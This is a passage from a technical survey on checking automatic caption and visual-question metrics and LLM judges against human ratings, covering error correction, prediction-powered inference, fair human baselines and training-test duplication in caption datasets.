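metric's score − human score = wrong acceptances − wrong rejections

X therefore loses 7.5 points and Y gains 7.25. Scoring more answers wouldn't help, because the wrong order would only look more certain.

A metric that often disagrees with people about single answers can still rank systems correctly. Suppose another metric accepts 65% of acceptable answers and 35% of unacceptable ones, whichever system wrote them. It agrees with people on only 65% of answers, but it still scores X above Y, at 56% to 54.5%. The gap between them has shrunk from 5 points to 1.5, so detecting it takes a lot of data. With 1,000 independent answers from each system, X scores higher about 75% of the time, and with 10,000, about 98% of the time.

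More data helps here because the errors favour neither system. In text search, by contrast, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that judge models clearly favoured search systems built on language models. Adding more judges may not remove such a bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judge models with human votes on pairs of responses. Different judges tended to disagree with people on the same pairs, and a majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge.

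### Captions: CapArena

Cheng and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on the same human choices between detailed captions. At the item level, they counted how often a metric's choice matched the rater's, including ties. At the system level, they replaced every human choice with the metric's and ranked the 14 systems again. They produced both the human and the metric rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength so that the differences in strength best predict which system wins.

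The last column of the table follows from Kendall's tau. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, so a metric puts 91 × (1 − tau)/2 of them in the wrong order.

| Metric | Same choice as people | Spearman, systems | Kendall's tau, systems | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge with reference | 62.7% | 0.943 | 0.846 | 7 |
| GPT-4o judge without reference | 62.8% | 0.930 | 0.802 | 9 |
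| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 0.890 | 0.736 | 12 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 | 0.582 | 19 |
| Longer caption wins | 58.5% | 0.710 | 0.582 | 19 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.424 | 0.319 | 31 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.574 | −0.451 | 66 |

METEOR agreed with people slightly more often than VDC-Score on single captions, but it put seven more pairs of systems in the wrong order. Choosing the longer caption agreed with people more often than either metric. That rule always favours systems that write longer captions, so its errors don't average out.

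To measure such favouritism, Cheng and colleagues calculated each system's average win rate according to the metric and subtracted its win rate according to people. The average size of the difference was 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for the GPT-4o judge. They conclude that the judge's disagreements with people are mostly random.

The judge was also more often wrong about systems of similar quality, where a mistake changes the ranking less than confusing a strong system with a weak one. It agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between the systems furthest apart in quality, but on only 56% between the closest ones. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a 2026 study by Brocai and Becker that found the same pattern in rankings of text.

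Cheng and colleagues then built an automatic benchmark, CapArena-Auto, around the judge with references. It compares a new system's captions for 600 images with those of three baseline systems of different quality. Each win adds a point and each loss subtracts one. They report a 94.3% correlation with the human ranking, which is a Spearman coefficient of 0.943, not the percentage of pairs in the right order. Kendall's tau was 0.824, which corresponds to eight of the 91 pairs of systems being in the wrong order.

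Some of those eight may not be real mistakes, because the human ranking is uncertain too. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a strength of 1141 and InternVL2-26B had 1139, which predicts that Gemini would win 50.3% of the time. LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, had 638, more than 200 below the next system, so almost any reasonable metric would put it last. A high correlation is easier to reach when systems differ this much.

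### Questions about local knowledge: CUS-QA

For *CUS-QA*, native speakers wrote questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, including some about photographs (for example, which Slovak cave a photograph shows). Two raters judged every answer, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. The table gives correlations between several metrics and these verdicts. BLEURT is a trained metric that compares an answer with a reference, and chrF counts the short character sequences that the answer and reference share. M-Prometheus is a language model trained specifically as a judge.

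| Metric | Text questions, answers | Text questions, systems | Visual questions, answers | Visual questions, systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 judge | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| M-Prometheus judge | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| BLEURT | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| chrF | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

Every metric correlated better with human judgement on systems than on single answers, although the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. The system figures are Spearman coefficients averaged over countries and languages, while the answer figures are correlations between a score and a yes-or-no verdict.

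On visual questions, agreement with human judgement fell for the metrics that compare wording, most of all for chrF, but the LLaMA judge did as well as before. Even the best open-weight system got fewer than 30% of these questions right. Much of the variation in chrF's scores there probably came from differences between wrong answers, which don't matter to people.

The scores for text questions in Czech show how a judge can misjudge some answers and still rank systems correctly. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of answers accepted.

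| System | People | LLaMA 3.3 judge | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 58.7 | 57.4 | 42.4 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 39.2 | 39.1 | 32.6 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 35.5 | 35.8 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 28.7 | 28.7 | 26.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 | 22.8 | 20.2 |

The judge was within 1.3 points of the human score for every system, and it slightly underrated answers from its own model. Over all the text questions, it wrongly accepted about 5% of answers and wrongly rejected about 4%. It disagreed with people on about 9% of answers, but the two kinds of error nearly cancelled, so the average score moved by only one point. They cancelled less for English questions about Czechia, where the judge wrongly accepted 8% of answers and wrongly rejected 5%.

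chrF put EuroLLM and LLaMA 3.1 in the wrong order, and this one swap lowers Spearman's coefficient from 1 to 0.9. With five systems and no ties, the coefficient can only change in steps of 0.1, so a few close pairs can have a large effect. On the Czech visual questions, for example, the judge's scores for Gemma 3 and LLaMA 3.2 differed by one answer out of 226.

### What six systems can show

An earlier study illustrates the problem of having few systems. *Fully Authentic Visual Question Answering Dataset from Online Communities* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced VQAonline, a dataset of questions with images from the Stack Exchange forums, where answers average 173 words. Ten experts in different subjects each rated six systems' answers to 20 questions as incorrect (0), partially correct (0.5) or correct (1). The researchers averaged these 1,200 ratings by system before correlating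 them with the metrics, which left six points for each correlation.

To test whether a Pearson correlation *r* from *n* points could be due to chance, we calculate

*t* = *r* × √((*n* − 2)/(1 − *r*²))

With six points, the result is significant at the usual 5% level if *t* is above 2.776 or below −2.776. Solving for *r* gives a threshold of 2.776/√(2.776² + 4), or 0.81. A correlation of 0.7, which would look strong in most studies, wouldn't be significant here.

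| Metric | Correlation with human averages | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 judge | 0.975 | 0.001 |
| METEOR | 0.971 | 0.001 |
| BERTScore | 0.900 | 0.015 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.892 | 0.017 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.874 | 0.023 |
| CLIPScore | 0.662 | 0.152 |

Five of the six correlations pass the threshold, but the data are weak evidence of which of those five metrics is best. The approximate 95% interval is 0.75 to 0.997 for METEOR and 0.21 to 0.99 for ROUGE-L.

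The systems were also easy to tell apart. Their average human ratings were 0.76, 0.57, 0.50, 0.37, 0.12 and 0.10, so four were fairly good and two were very poor. A metric that scored the four better systems 1 and the other two 0 would correlate with the human averages at 0.874, the same as ROUGE-L, without ranking the four against each other. On the full dataset, ROUGE-L did little more than separate the systems into two groups, giving five of them scores of 0.16, 0.15, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.09.

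More ratings per system would make the six averages more precise, but there would still be only six of them. To show that a metric ranks systems well, researchers need more systems, including several of similar quality.

### Correcting a score from the two error rates

If researchers know how often a metric makes each kind of error, they can correct its score for a system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *s* be the metric's score and, as before, *c* and *e* the shares of acceptable and unacceptable answers that it accepts. Then

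corrected score = (*s* − *e*)/(*c* − *e*)

For system X, this gives (0.625 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10), or 0.70, which matches the human score. For system Y, using its own error rates, it gives (0.7225 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 0.65, which puts X correctly ahead of Y again. The divisor is Youden's *J*.

In practice, researchers have to estimate *c* and *e* from a sample of answers that people have also rated, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

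(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)²·*e*(1 − *e*)/*m*₀ + *a*²·*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁)/(*c* − *e*)²

where *a* is the corrected score, *n* the number of answers the metric scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable answers in the rated sample. Suppose the metric scores 10,000 of X's answers and people rate 200 others, accepting 140. The 95% margin of error is then about 6.4 percentage points. But if the researchers ignored the metric and reported the share of the 200 answers that people accepted, the margin would also be about 6.4 points. The correction has removed the bias without making the ratings go any further.

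Lee and colleagues work out when the metric helps. If it is equally good at recognizing acceptable and unacceptable answers, it has to get at least 85% of each right. At 90%, it helps only if the system's true score is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes comparing chatbot replies, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of such comparisons.

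This correction works even if the rated sample contains a different share of acceptable answers than the full test. So a team could include extra bad answers to estimate *e* more precisely, as long as the metric's error rates on those answers are typical.

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have developed another way to combine a few human ratings with many metric scores, called prediction-powered inference. It starts with the metric's average over all the answers. It then adds the average difference between human and metric verdicts on the rated sample:

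estimate = metric's average on all answers + average of (human verdict − metric verdict) on rated answers

Suppose people accept 71% of the 200 rated answers from X and the metric accepts 63.5% of them. The metric's rate is 7.5 points too low on this sample, so the estimate is 62.5% + 7.5%, or 70%. The method does not need separate error rates and works for graded scores too. The rated answers must be a random sample of the answers being tested.

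A refinement called PPI++ reduces the metric's influence if it is a poor guide to the human verdicts:

estimate = human average on rated answers + λ × (metric's average on all answers − its average on rated answers)

If λ (lambda) is 0, the estimate is the human average, and if λ is 1, it is the basic method's estimate. The estimate for X is most precise when λ is about 0.67, which gives 71% − 0.67 × 1%, or 70.3%. The margin of error falls from 6.4 points to about 4.5, so 200 ratings give the precision that would otherwise require roughly 400. The Rogan–Gladen correction gained no such precision from the same metric.

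Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to the difference between two systems and test it on machine translation. Like Dilanni and Deutsch, they work with the differences between two outputs' scores for the same input. If there are many more unrated inputs than rated ones, the share of human ratings that the metric saves is approximately

saving ≈ (correlation between the human differences and the metric differences)²

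A correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the ratings, while 0.3 saves only 9%, so item-level agreement matters again even when the aim is to rank systems. The rated sample corrects a metric's constant bias towards one system, but a metric saves no ratings if its scores are uncorrelated with human ratings of individual predictions. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that tends to rank predictions backwards can save ratings.

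Bias correction can't save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, according to a 2025 proof cited in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Small human-labelled samples also leave a ranking uncertain. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), rankings based on human-verified answers to 5% of the questions in GPQA, a science test, had a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking, but the 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 0.89.

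Prediction-powered inference needs extra care in arena-style tests. Most versions assume that researchers select items without regard to earlier results, but CapArena chose which systems to compare next partly based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to such cases.

### When error rates differ between systems

Estimating a judge's error rates once and using them for every system can make comparisons less accurate, although new systems would then need no human ratings. If we correct Y's score with X's error rates, we get (0.7225 − 0.10)/0.75, or 83%. Y then appears to lead X by 13 points, compared with almost 10 before the correction, although it is really 5 points behind. Dividing by *J* magnifies the error, and a smaller *J* magnifies it more.

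In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this with real data. Two judge models marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to exam questions with known correct answers. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
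|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate ratings for each system | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error in the raw scores, and nothing in its interval indicates a problem. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The low *J* for Gemma also explains why separate error rates gave such a wide interval, since the formula divides by a number close to zero. PPI++ ranked the two systems correctly but overestimated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

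Checking whether *J* differs between systems is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will rank them correctly. On mathematics questions, the difference in *J* could have been due to chance, and Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Small errors matter most when two systems are close, which is often when researchers want a metric to decide between them.

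These were text questions, but the same arithmetic applies to captions and answers about images. A team comparing two captioning systems should have people rate captions from both, preferably for the same images.

### Guidance on reporting

Official guidance on using judge models is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invites comments on the US standards agency's draft guidance by March 31, 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network that includes the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, builds on that draft. It recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and checking the grader for bias. Both documents are about language models, but this advice applies equally well to vision-language systems.

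Fiedler gives more specific recommendations. A report should state whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method. It should give the size of the rated sample and say whether each system had its own sample. It should report the judge's two error rates, *J*, and the difference in *J* between systems, each with a confidence interval. It should also state which sources of uncertainty the interval for a system's score covers, because a large test set reduces the uncertainty from sampling answers but not the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

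If *J* is low or differs clearly between systems, Fiedler advises researchers to make a weaker claim rather than pick the correction that gives the most favourable result. For the biology questions, the researchers could fairly have reported that this judge wasn't good enough to compare the two systems.

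## How closely people agree with one another

RadMatch, the metric for radiology reports, had a tau of 0.45 with radiologists' counts of significant errors, compared with 0.40 between two radiologists who counted separately. Without that comparison, 0.45 would look poor. To interpret an agreement figure, we need a human baseline, which is the score a person would get in the metric's place. The most common way of calculating this baseline makes metrics look better than they are.

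### Why the usual comparison favours the metric

Many studies compare how well raters agree with one another to how well the metric agrees with the raters' pooled label. This comparison favours the metric, because pooling partly cancels out individual raters' mistakes and so makes the pooled label easier to agree with than a single rater's label.

Suppose six people each give the right verdict on 80% of answers and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the answers. The majority verdict of five of them is right 94% of the time. A metric that is also right 80% of the time agrees with that majority on 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.06, or about 76.5%, of the answers. The metric is as good as one person, yet it seems more than eight points better when this figure is compared with the 68% agreement between two people. The sixth person, compared with the same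 majority, also scores 76.5%.

### Holding out one rater at a time

A fair baseline gives people the same kind of target as the metric:

1. Set aside one rater's ratings.
2. Pool the other raters' ratings of each prediction, for example by taking the median.
3. Pair each rating by the held-out rater with the pooled label from the others.
4. Do the same for every other rater, and calculate agreement over all the pairs.
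5. Calculate the metric's agreement with the pooled label, using the same statistic.

Holding out each rater in turn keeps the baseline from depending on one unusually careful or careless person. The method works best with at least four raters. With three, only two remain to form the label, so few of their mistakes cancel out.

A small mismatch remains if researchers compare the metric with the median of all six raters but each person with the median of the other five. They can remove it by comparing the metric with the medians of those same groups of five.

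### GPT-4's lead on commit messages

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* applies this method to judge models. Its data are texts about software, not images, but the calculation is the same for captions or answers. In one dataset, six people rated each of 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. They rated each message from 0 to 4 for how well it described what had changed and, separately, for how well it explained why. In another, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were.

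The table gives Krippendorff's alpha. The judge for commit messages is GPT-4, the best judge in the original study. The judge for readability is Mistral Large, the best judge in the original study among those available through an API. "Contested" messages are those whose highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

| Ratings | Raters with one another | Held-out rater with the others' median | Judge with the median |
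|---|---|---|---|
| What changed, all 400 messages | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Why it changed, all 400 messages | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Why it changed, 200 contested messages | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Readability, all 124 pieces of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

On the contested messages, GPT-4 leads people by 0.24 (before rounding) in the usual comparison. Its lead over held-out raters is only 0.06, which could be due to chance. The researchers also scored GPT-4 and the held-out rater against the same five people, and used only those five to decide which messages were contested. In that comparison, GPT-4 was 0.04 behind, which could also be due to chance.

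The judge also seems to beat people in the second and fourth rows until we use the fairer baseline. Mistral Large goes from 0.05 ahead on readability to 0.12 behind, although that difference isn't significant either because there are so few pieces of code.

Newer models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on why the code had changed, well below the 0.78 of a held-out rater. On the contested messages they scored 0.50 to 0.56, above the 0.40 between raters but below the fair baseline of 0.57.

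Researchers can also avoid pooling by treating the judge as one more rater. They calculate agreement for every pair of people and for the judge paired with each person, then compare the averages. Over all messages, people agreed with one another slightly better than GPT-4 agreed with them (0.69 against 0.65 for why the code had changed). On the contested messages, GPT-4 agreed with people better than they agreed with one another, by a small but significant 0.07. However, this comparison doesn't correct for how the contested messages were selected.

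### Choosing items because people disagreed

Elangovan and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single agreement figure hides too much. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, they grouped items by how many raters gave the panel's most common or median score, and recommended reporting the judge's agreement separately for each level of consensus. They found that on disputed items, an automatic judge can agree with the majority label more closely than people agree with one another. Their recommendation doesn't include a standard for when a judge is good enough. It also assumes the pooled label is right at every level of consensus, an assumption that is weakest where raters are split and several verdicts may be defensible.

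Sorting items this way also creates a bias. Suppose three equally good people accept or reject the same answers, and we keep only the answers on which the first two disagree. Those two now agree 0% of the time by selection, while the third person must side with one of them on every answer and so agrees with each about half the time. The third person seems to match the others far better than they match each other, but only because we selected the answers using the first two people's verdicts and not the third's. A judge model is in the third person's position, so it gets the same false advantage.

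The researchers found this effect in ratings of code summaries (short descriptions of what a piece of code does). Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 for how adequately it covered the code. When all three gave different scores, a held-out rater's agreement with the others was close to zero, and GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 for summaries of both Java and Python code. The researchers then put a person in the judge's role by holding out one rater, and called a summary contested if the other two disagreed about it.

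| On contested summaries | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of a held-out person in the judge's role | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Lead of GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries, against the same two raters | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A person in the judge's role had a larger lead than GPT-4-turbo, so GPT-4-turbo's lead isn't evidence that it judges better than a human.

Studies with six or more raters can avoid the problem directly by using one group of three to decide which items are contested and the other group to provide the ratings for the comparison. The researchers did this for the commit messages with all 20 ways of choosing the first group. On average, GPT-4's lead on the contested messages was 0.03.

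The bias is reversed if we keep only items on which all raters agree, because the held-out rater's agreement is then perfect by construction and any judge will seem worse. When the researchers used only the other five raters to decide which commit messages were unanimous, the held-out rater's agreement fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what had changed and to 0.76 for why. GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower.

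### A scale from chance to human agreement

Results for several levels of consensus make it hard to rank many judges. The same researchers propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for agreement as close as that between two people. For each item, let *H* be the average distance between two people's ratings, *J* the average distance between the judge's rating and a person's, and *R* the distance expected from a scorer who ignores the item and draws ratings as often as people use them. Each item has a weight *w* = *R* − *H*, or zero if that is negative, and

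score = Σ *w*(*R* − *J*) / Σ *w*(*R* − *H*)

In the researchers' example, all five ratings are equally common, so a random scorer picks each one a fifth of the time. Three people rate the first item 5, 5 and 5, which gives *H* = 0, *R* = 2 and a weight of 2. They rate the second 4, 4 and 3, which gives *H* = 0.67, *R* = 1.33 and a weight of 0.67. They rate the third 1, 3 and 5. These ratings are further apart than random scoring would put them, so the item has a weight of zero and doesn't affect the score. A judge that gives a 4 to each of the first two items scores 2.67/4.44, or 0.60, which means it has covered 60% of the weighted distance between chance and human agreement.

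On commit messages, GPT-4 scores 0.75 for what changed and 0.87 for why. On readability, most judges score between 0.6 and 1.0 with widely overlapping intervals, because the students' ratings agreed barely more than random scores would. The method also gives little weight to the items people disagree on most, so it can't show how a judge handles them.

### Caption metrics against people

On captions, some metrics do better than a fair human baseline. Zhang and colleagues calculated such a baseline for three of their caption collections. For each rating of a caption, they treated the average of the caption's other ratings as a metric's score. They left out captions with the lowest score, which nearly every metric can identify, and calculated Kendall's tau.

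| Collection | Human baseline | Best metric | Metrics significantly below the baseline | Metrics significantly above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 0.311 | 0.335 | 22 of 31 | 3 |
| Spica | 0.302 | 0.339 | 19 of 30 | 3 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 0.525 | 0.533 | not stated | 0 |

The same three metrics score above the baseline on both Polaris and Spica. All three are judge models that saw the image and the references and were not trained on these ratings. Their leads on Polaris are small, between 0.017 and 0.024. The baseline is fairly demanding, since Polaris captions with more than one rating have about six on average, so the score used in place of the metric's is usually an average of several people's ratings. Some of the ratings are also debatable. In one case, people gave a high score to a caption about a minor part of the image, and every metric placed it near the bottom.

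Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *VELA*, tested people more directly. VELA is a trained metric for long captions, which average about 100 words in their dataset. At least three crowd workers scored each caption from 1 to 5 on descriptiveness (how much detail it covers), relevance (whether the details are right) and fluency, and the average of their scores was the target. Six other people rated the test captions, three on each of two test sets, and the researchers calculated each person's tau with the crowd's average. The table compares these people's average tau with VELA's and with that of GPT-4o, which judged the captions without references.

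| Criterion | People, set A | VELA, set A | GPT-4o, set A | People, set B | VELA, set B | GPT-4o, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Fluency | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Matsuda and colleagues describe VELA's results as superhuman. VELA clearly beats the average person on fluency, but it is level or slightly ahead on descriptiveness and behind on relevance, the criterion that depends most on checking the image. VELA and the six people were scored against the same target, but only VELA had trained on thousands of captions rated in the same way, so it could learn how such crowd workers use the scale. GPT-4o had no training on these ratings either, and its fluency scores are close to the human ones, which suggests that much of VELA's lead comes from its training.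 The two test sets are also small, with 206 captions in total.

### What it takes to beat one person

A metric can beat an individual rater simply by being more consistent. Suppose captions differ in quality, and each person's score is the true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. Two people's scores then have a correlation of 0.5. The average of *k* people's scores correlates with another person's score at

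1/√(2 × (1 + 1/*k*))

The average rating of two people correlates at 0.58 with another person's rating, and the average of five people correlates at 0.65. A metric that always gave the true quality would reach 0.71, so it could score higher than the average of five people. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their baseline as a reference point, not a ceiling.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove that a judge that predicts the raters' majority vote will always match the remaining raters at least as well as any rater who is held out. This applies to accept/reject verdicts and other categories. For numerical scores, the same is true of a judge that predicts the average. A program that counted the raters' votes would therefore equal or beat every rater on every item, without any ability to judge captions.

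A metric that beats one rater predicts the group's opinion better than that person does, but this doesn't show that it detects things people miss. If all the raters overlook a wrong detail in a caption and the metric penalises it, the metric's agreement with them goes down. To support a claim that a metric is more accurate than people, researchers need evidence from outside the ratings, such as errors they planted or answers they can verify.

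### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Calderon and colleagues also turn the held-out comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three raters and usually between 50 and 100 items. The researchers hold out each rater in turn and check, on every item, whether the judge or the held-out rater is closer to the remaining raters. When the ratings are categories, closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. If the remaining raters said "accept", "accept" and "reject", a judge that accepts matches two of three and a held-out rater who rejects matches one, so the judge wins that item. A tie counts as a win for both.

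Let *ρ*_judge be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the held-out rater, and *ρ*_rater the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that rater if a t-test shows, at the 5% level, that

*ρ*_judge > *ρ*_rater − *ε*

Here *ε* (epsilon) is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests.

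The allowance, *ε*, can change the result. Suppose that on 100 items the judge and a rater tie 70 times, the judge is closer 12 times and the rater is closer 18 times. Then *ρ*_judge is 0.82 and *ρ*_rater is 0.88. With *ε* at 0.2, the *p*-value is about 0.006 and the judge beats the rater, although the rater was closer more often. With *ε* at 0.1, the *p*-value is about 0.23 and the judge does not beat the rater. Passing therefore means that the judge is good enough given its cost, and a report should always state the allowance.

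The test assumes that the items are a random sample of those the judge will rate and that the raters' collective view is an acceptable substitute for the truth. If the raters are careless or unsuited to the task, a judge can pass by resembling them. If the raters disagree strongly with one another, a judge will usually fail, because the remaining raters give no clear target.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, two of which involved images. For one of the image datasets, six skilled raters had scored features of skin lesions in photographs. Two of the four models that could read images passed overall. All four passed on colour features but had difficulty with shape features, such as symmetry. A model can therefore pass on a whole dataset even though people are still needed to judge some of the criteria.

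### When different people rate different items

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with each rater separately, so the same people have to rate all the items. Crowd workers often rate only a few items each, and many datasets don't record who gave which rating. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings, replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this hundreds of times.

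The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha), in at least about 95% of the repetitions. This margin is 0.04 if people's alpha is 0.60 and 0.01 if it is 0.90. In simulations with 200 items, the test passed 98% of judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

One real dataset allowed a similar check, because its photographs have known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

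None of the ten judge models passed on captions from Flickr8k-Expert. People's alpha there was 0.87, and a judge could lower it by at most 0.013 and still pass, but even the best judge lowered it to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues found that several metrics roughly matched people on the same collection, but they excluded the captions with the lowest score, which judge models identify less well.

Low human agreement creates the opposite problem by making the test too easy to pass. In one collection of preferences between generated images, people's alpha was 0.12 and the margin was therefore 0.088, so a judge could lower alpha to about 0.03 and stay within the margin. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only if people's alpha is at least 0.2.

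A judge can also pass by agreeing with the larger of two groups of raters who see the task differently. If the smaller group's view matters, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three ratings per item from each group. They also propose a stricter version that fails a judge for raising agreement too much, because a judge that always gives the majority view would hide real differences between people.

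## Whether agreement carries over to new data

People use a metric to score predictions that were not in its test, so high agreement with human judgement is useful only if the metric does about as well on new data. The first check for a trained metric is whether its training data included the test data.

### Test captions in the training data

Polaris, Nebula and Spica, the three newest collections of human-rated captions, each have a training set and a test set. Developers trained Polos on Polaris, DENEB on Nebula, and both Pearl and the judge model Rigel on Spica. The collections came out one after another and share many source images. Later papers also compare metrics trained on one collection using another's test set. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether captions from one collection's test set appear in another's training set.

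*LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) introduced Spica with 75,535 images, but Zhang and colleagues found only 61,571 different ones, because many appear under two file names. Since file names could not reliably identify duplicates, Zhang and colleagues computed a short code from the pixels of each image, so that identical images get identical codes. They counted a test entry as duplicated if the training set had the same image with exactly the same caption. The table shows the share of each test set that was duplicated.

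| Training set | Polaris test | Nebula test | Spica test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris (Polos) | 0% | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula (DENEB) | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Spica (Pearl, Rigel) | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The older collections, Flickr8k and Composite, had almost no duplicates. Exact matching missed very few, since allowing for resaved photographs and small differences in wording raised the four large shares by less than one percentage point.

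The Spica training set and the Polaris test set share some captions, and the average human rating is identical in both sets for 96.7% of them. One shared caption has the same eight ratings in the same order. A metric trained on Spica and tested on Polaris is therefore trained on some of the ratings used to test it.

Polaris stores each rating as a separate entry, so the 68.4% of entries corresponds to only 32% of the test captions. The 68.4% figure matters more for Kendall's tau, which researchers calculate over entries.

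### Do the duplicates raise a metric's score?

A metric doesn't necessarily benefit from duplicates in its training data. One way to check is to remove them, retrain the metric and see whether tau falls. Pearl's tau on the Polaris test set was 0.613 with the full Spica training set and 0.576 without the duplicates. However, the second version also had 14% less training data, which could have lowered tau for reasons unrelated to memorization.

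Zhang and colleagues compared the same two versions of Pearl on different parts of the test set to distinguish between the two explanations. A general loss of quality should lower tau on every part, while the loss of memorized answers should lower it only on the duplicated captions.

They also trained a control version that kept the duplicates but left out the same number of other entries, which were similar to the duplicates in number of ratings, average score and whether they had references. The table shows how far each version was ahead of the Pearl trained without duplicates, in points of 0.01 tau averaged over three trainings.

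| Part of the Polaris test set | Entries | Full training set | Control, duplicates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated captions | 17,856 | +6.4 | +7.4 |
| Other captions of images in the training set | 5,987 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Images not in the training set | 2,279 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The gain from the full training set was 5.2 points larger on duplicated captions than on new images, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 6.4. The amount of data can't explain the gain on duplicated captions, because the control version kept all of it with no more data than the version without duplicates.

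The second row is weak evidence that sharing only an image has no effect, because 84% of its entries have the lowest human score. Nearly every metric ranks those entries correctly, so tau can hardly change. Among captions above the lowest score, the full training set gave a gain of 2.6 points for entries that share only an image, compared with 2.2 for new images and 6.9 for duplicates. A shared image alone makes no clear difference among these captions, but with only 958 entries the researchers couldn't rule out an effect of a few points.

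A further sign of memorization is that the gain grew as Pearl made repeated passes through the training data. On the duplicated captions, the versions trained with duplicates led by 2.5 points after the first pass, about seven after the third and 10.4 after the fifth. On all other captions, all versions stayed within half a point of each other. The 10.4-point lead is uncertain because only one training run of each kind was still going by the fifth pass, but 11 of the 12 were still going after the third.

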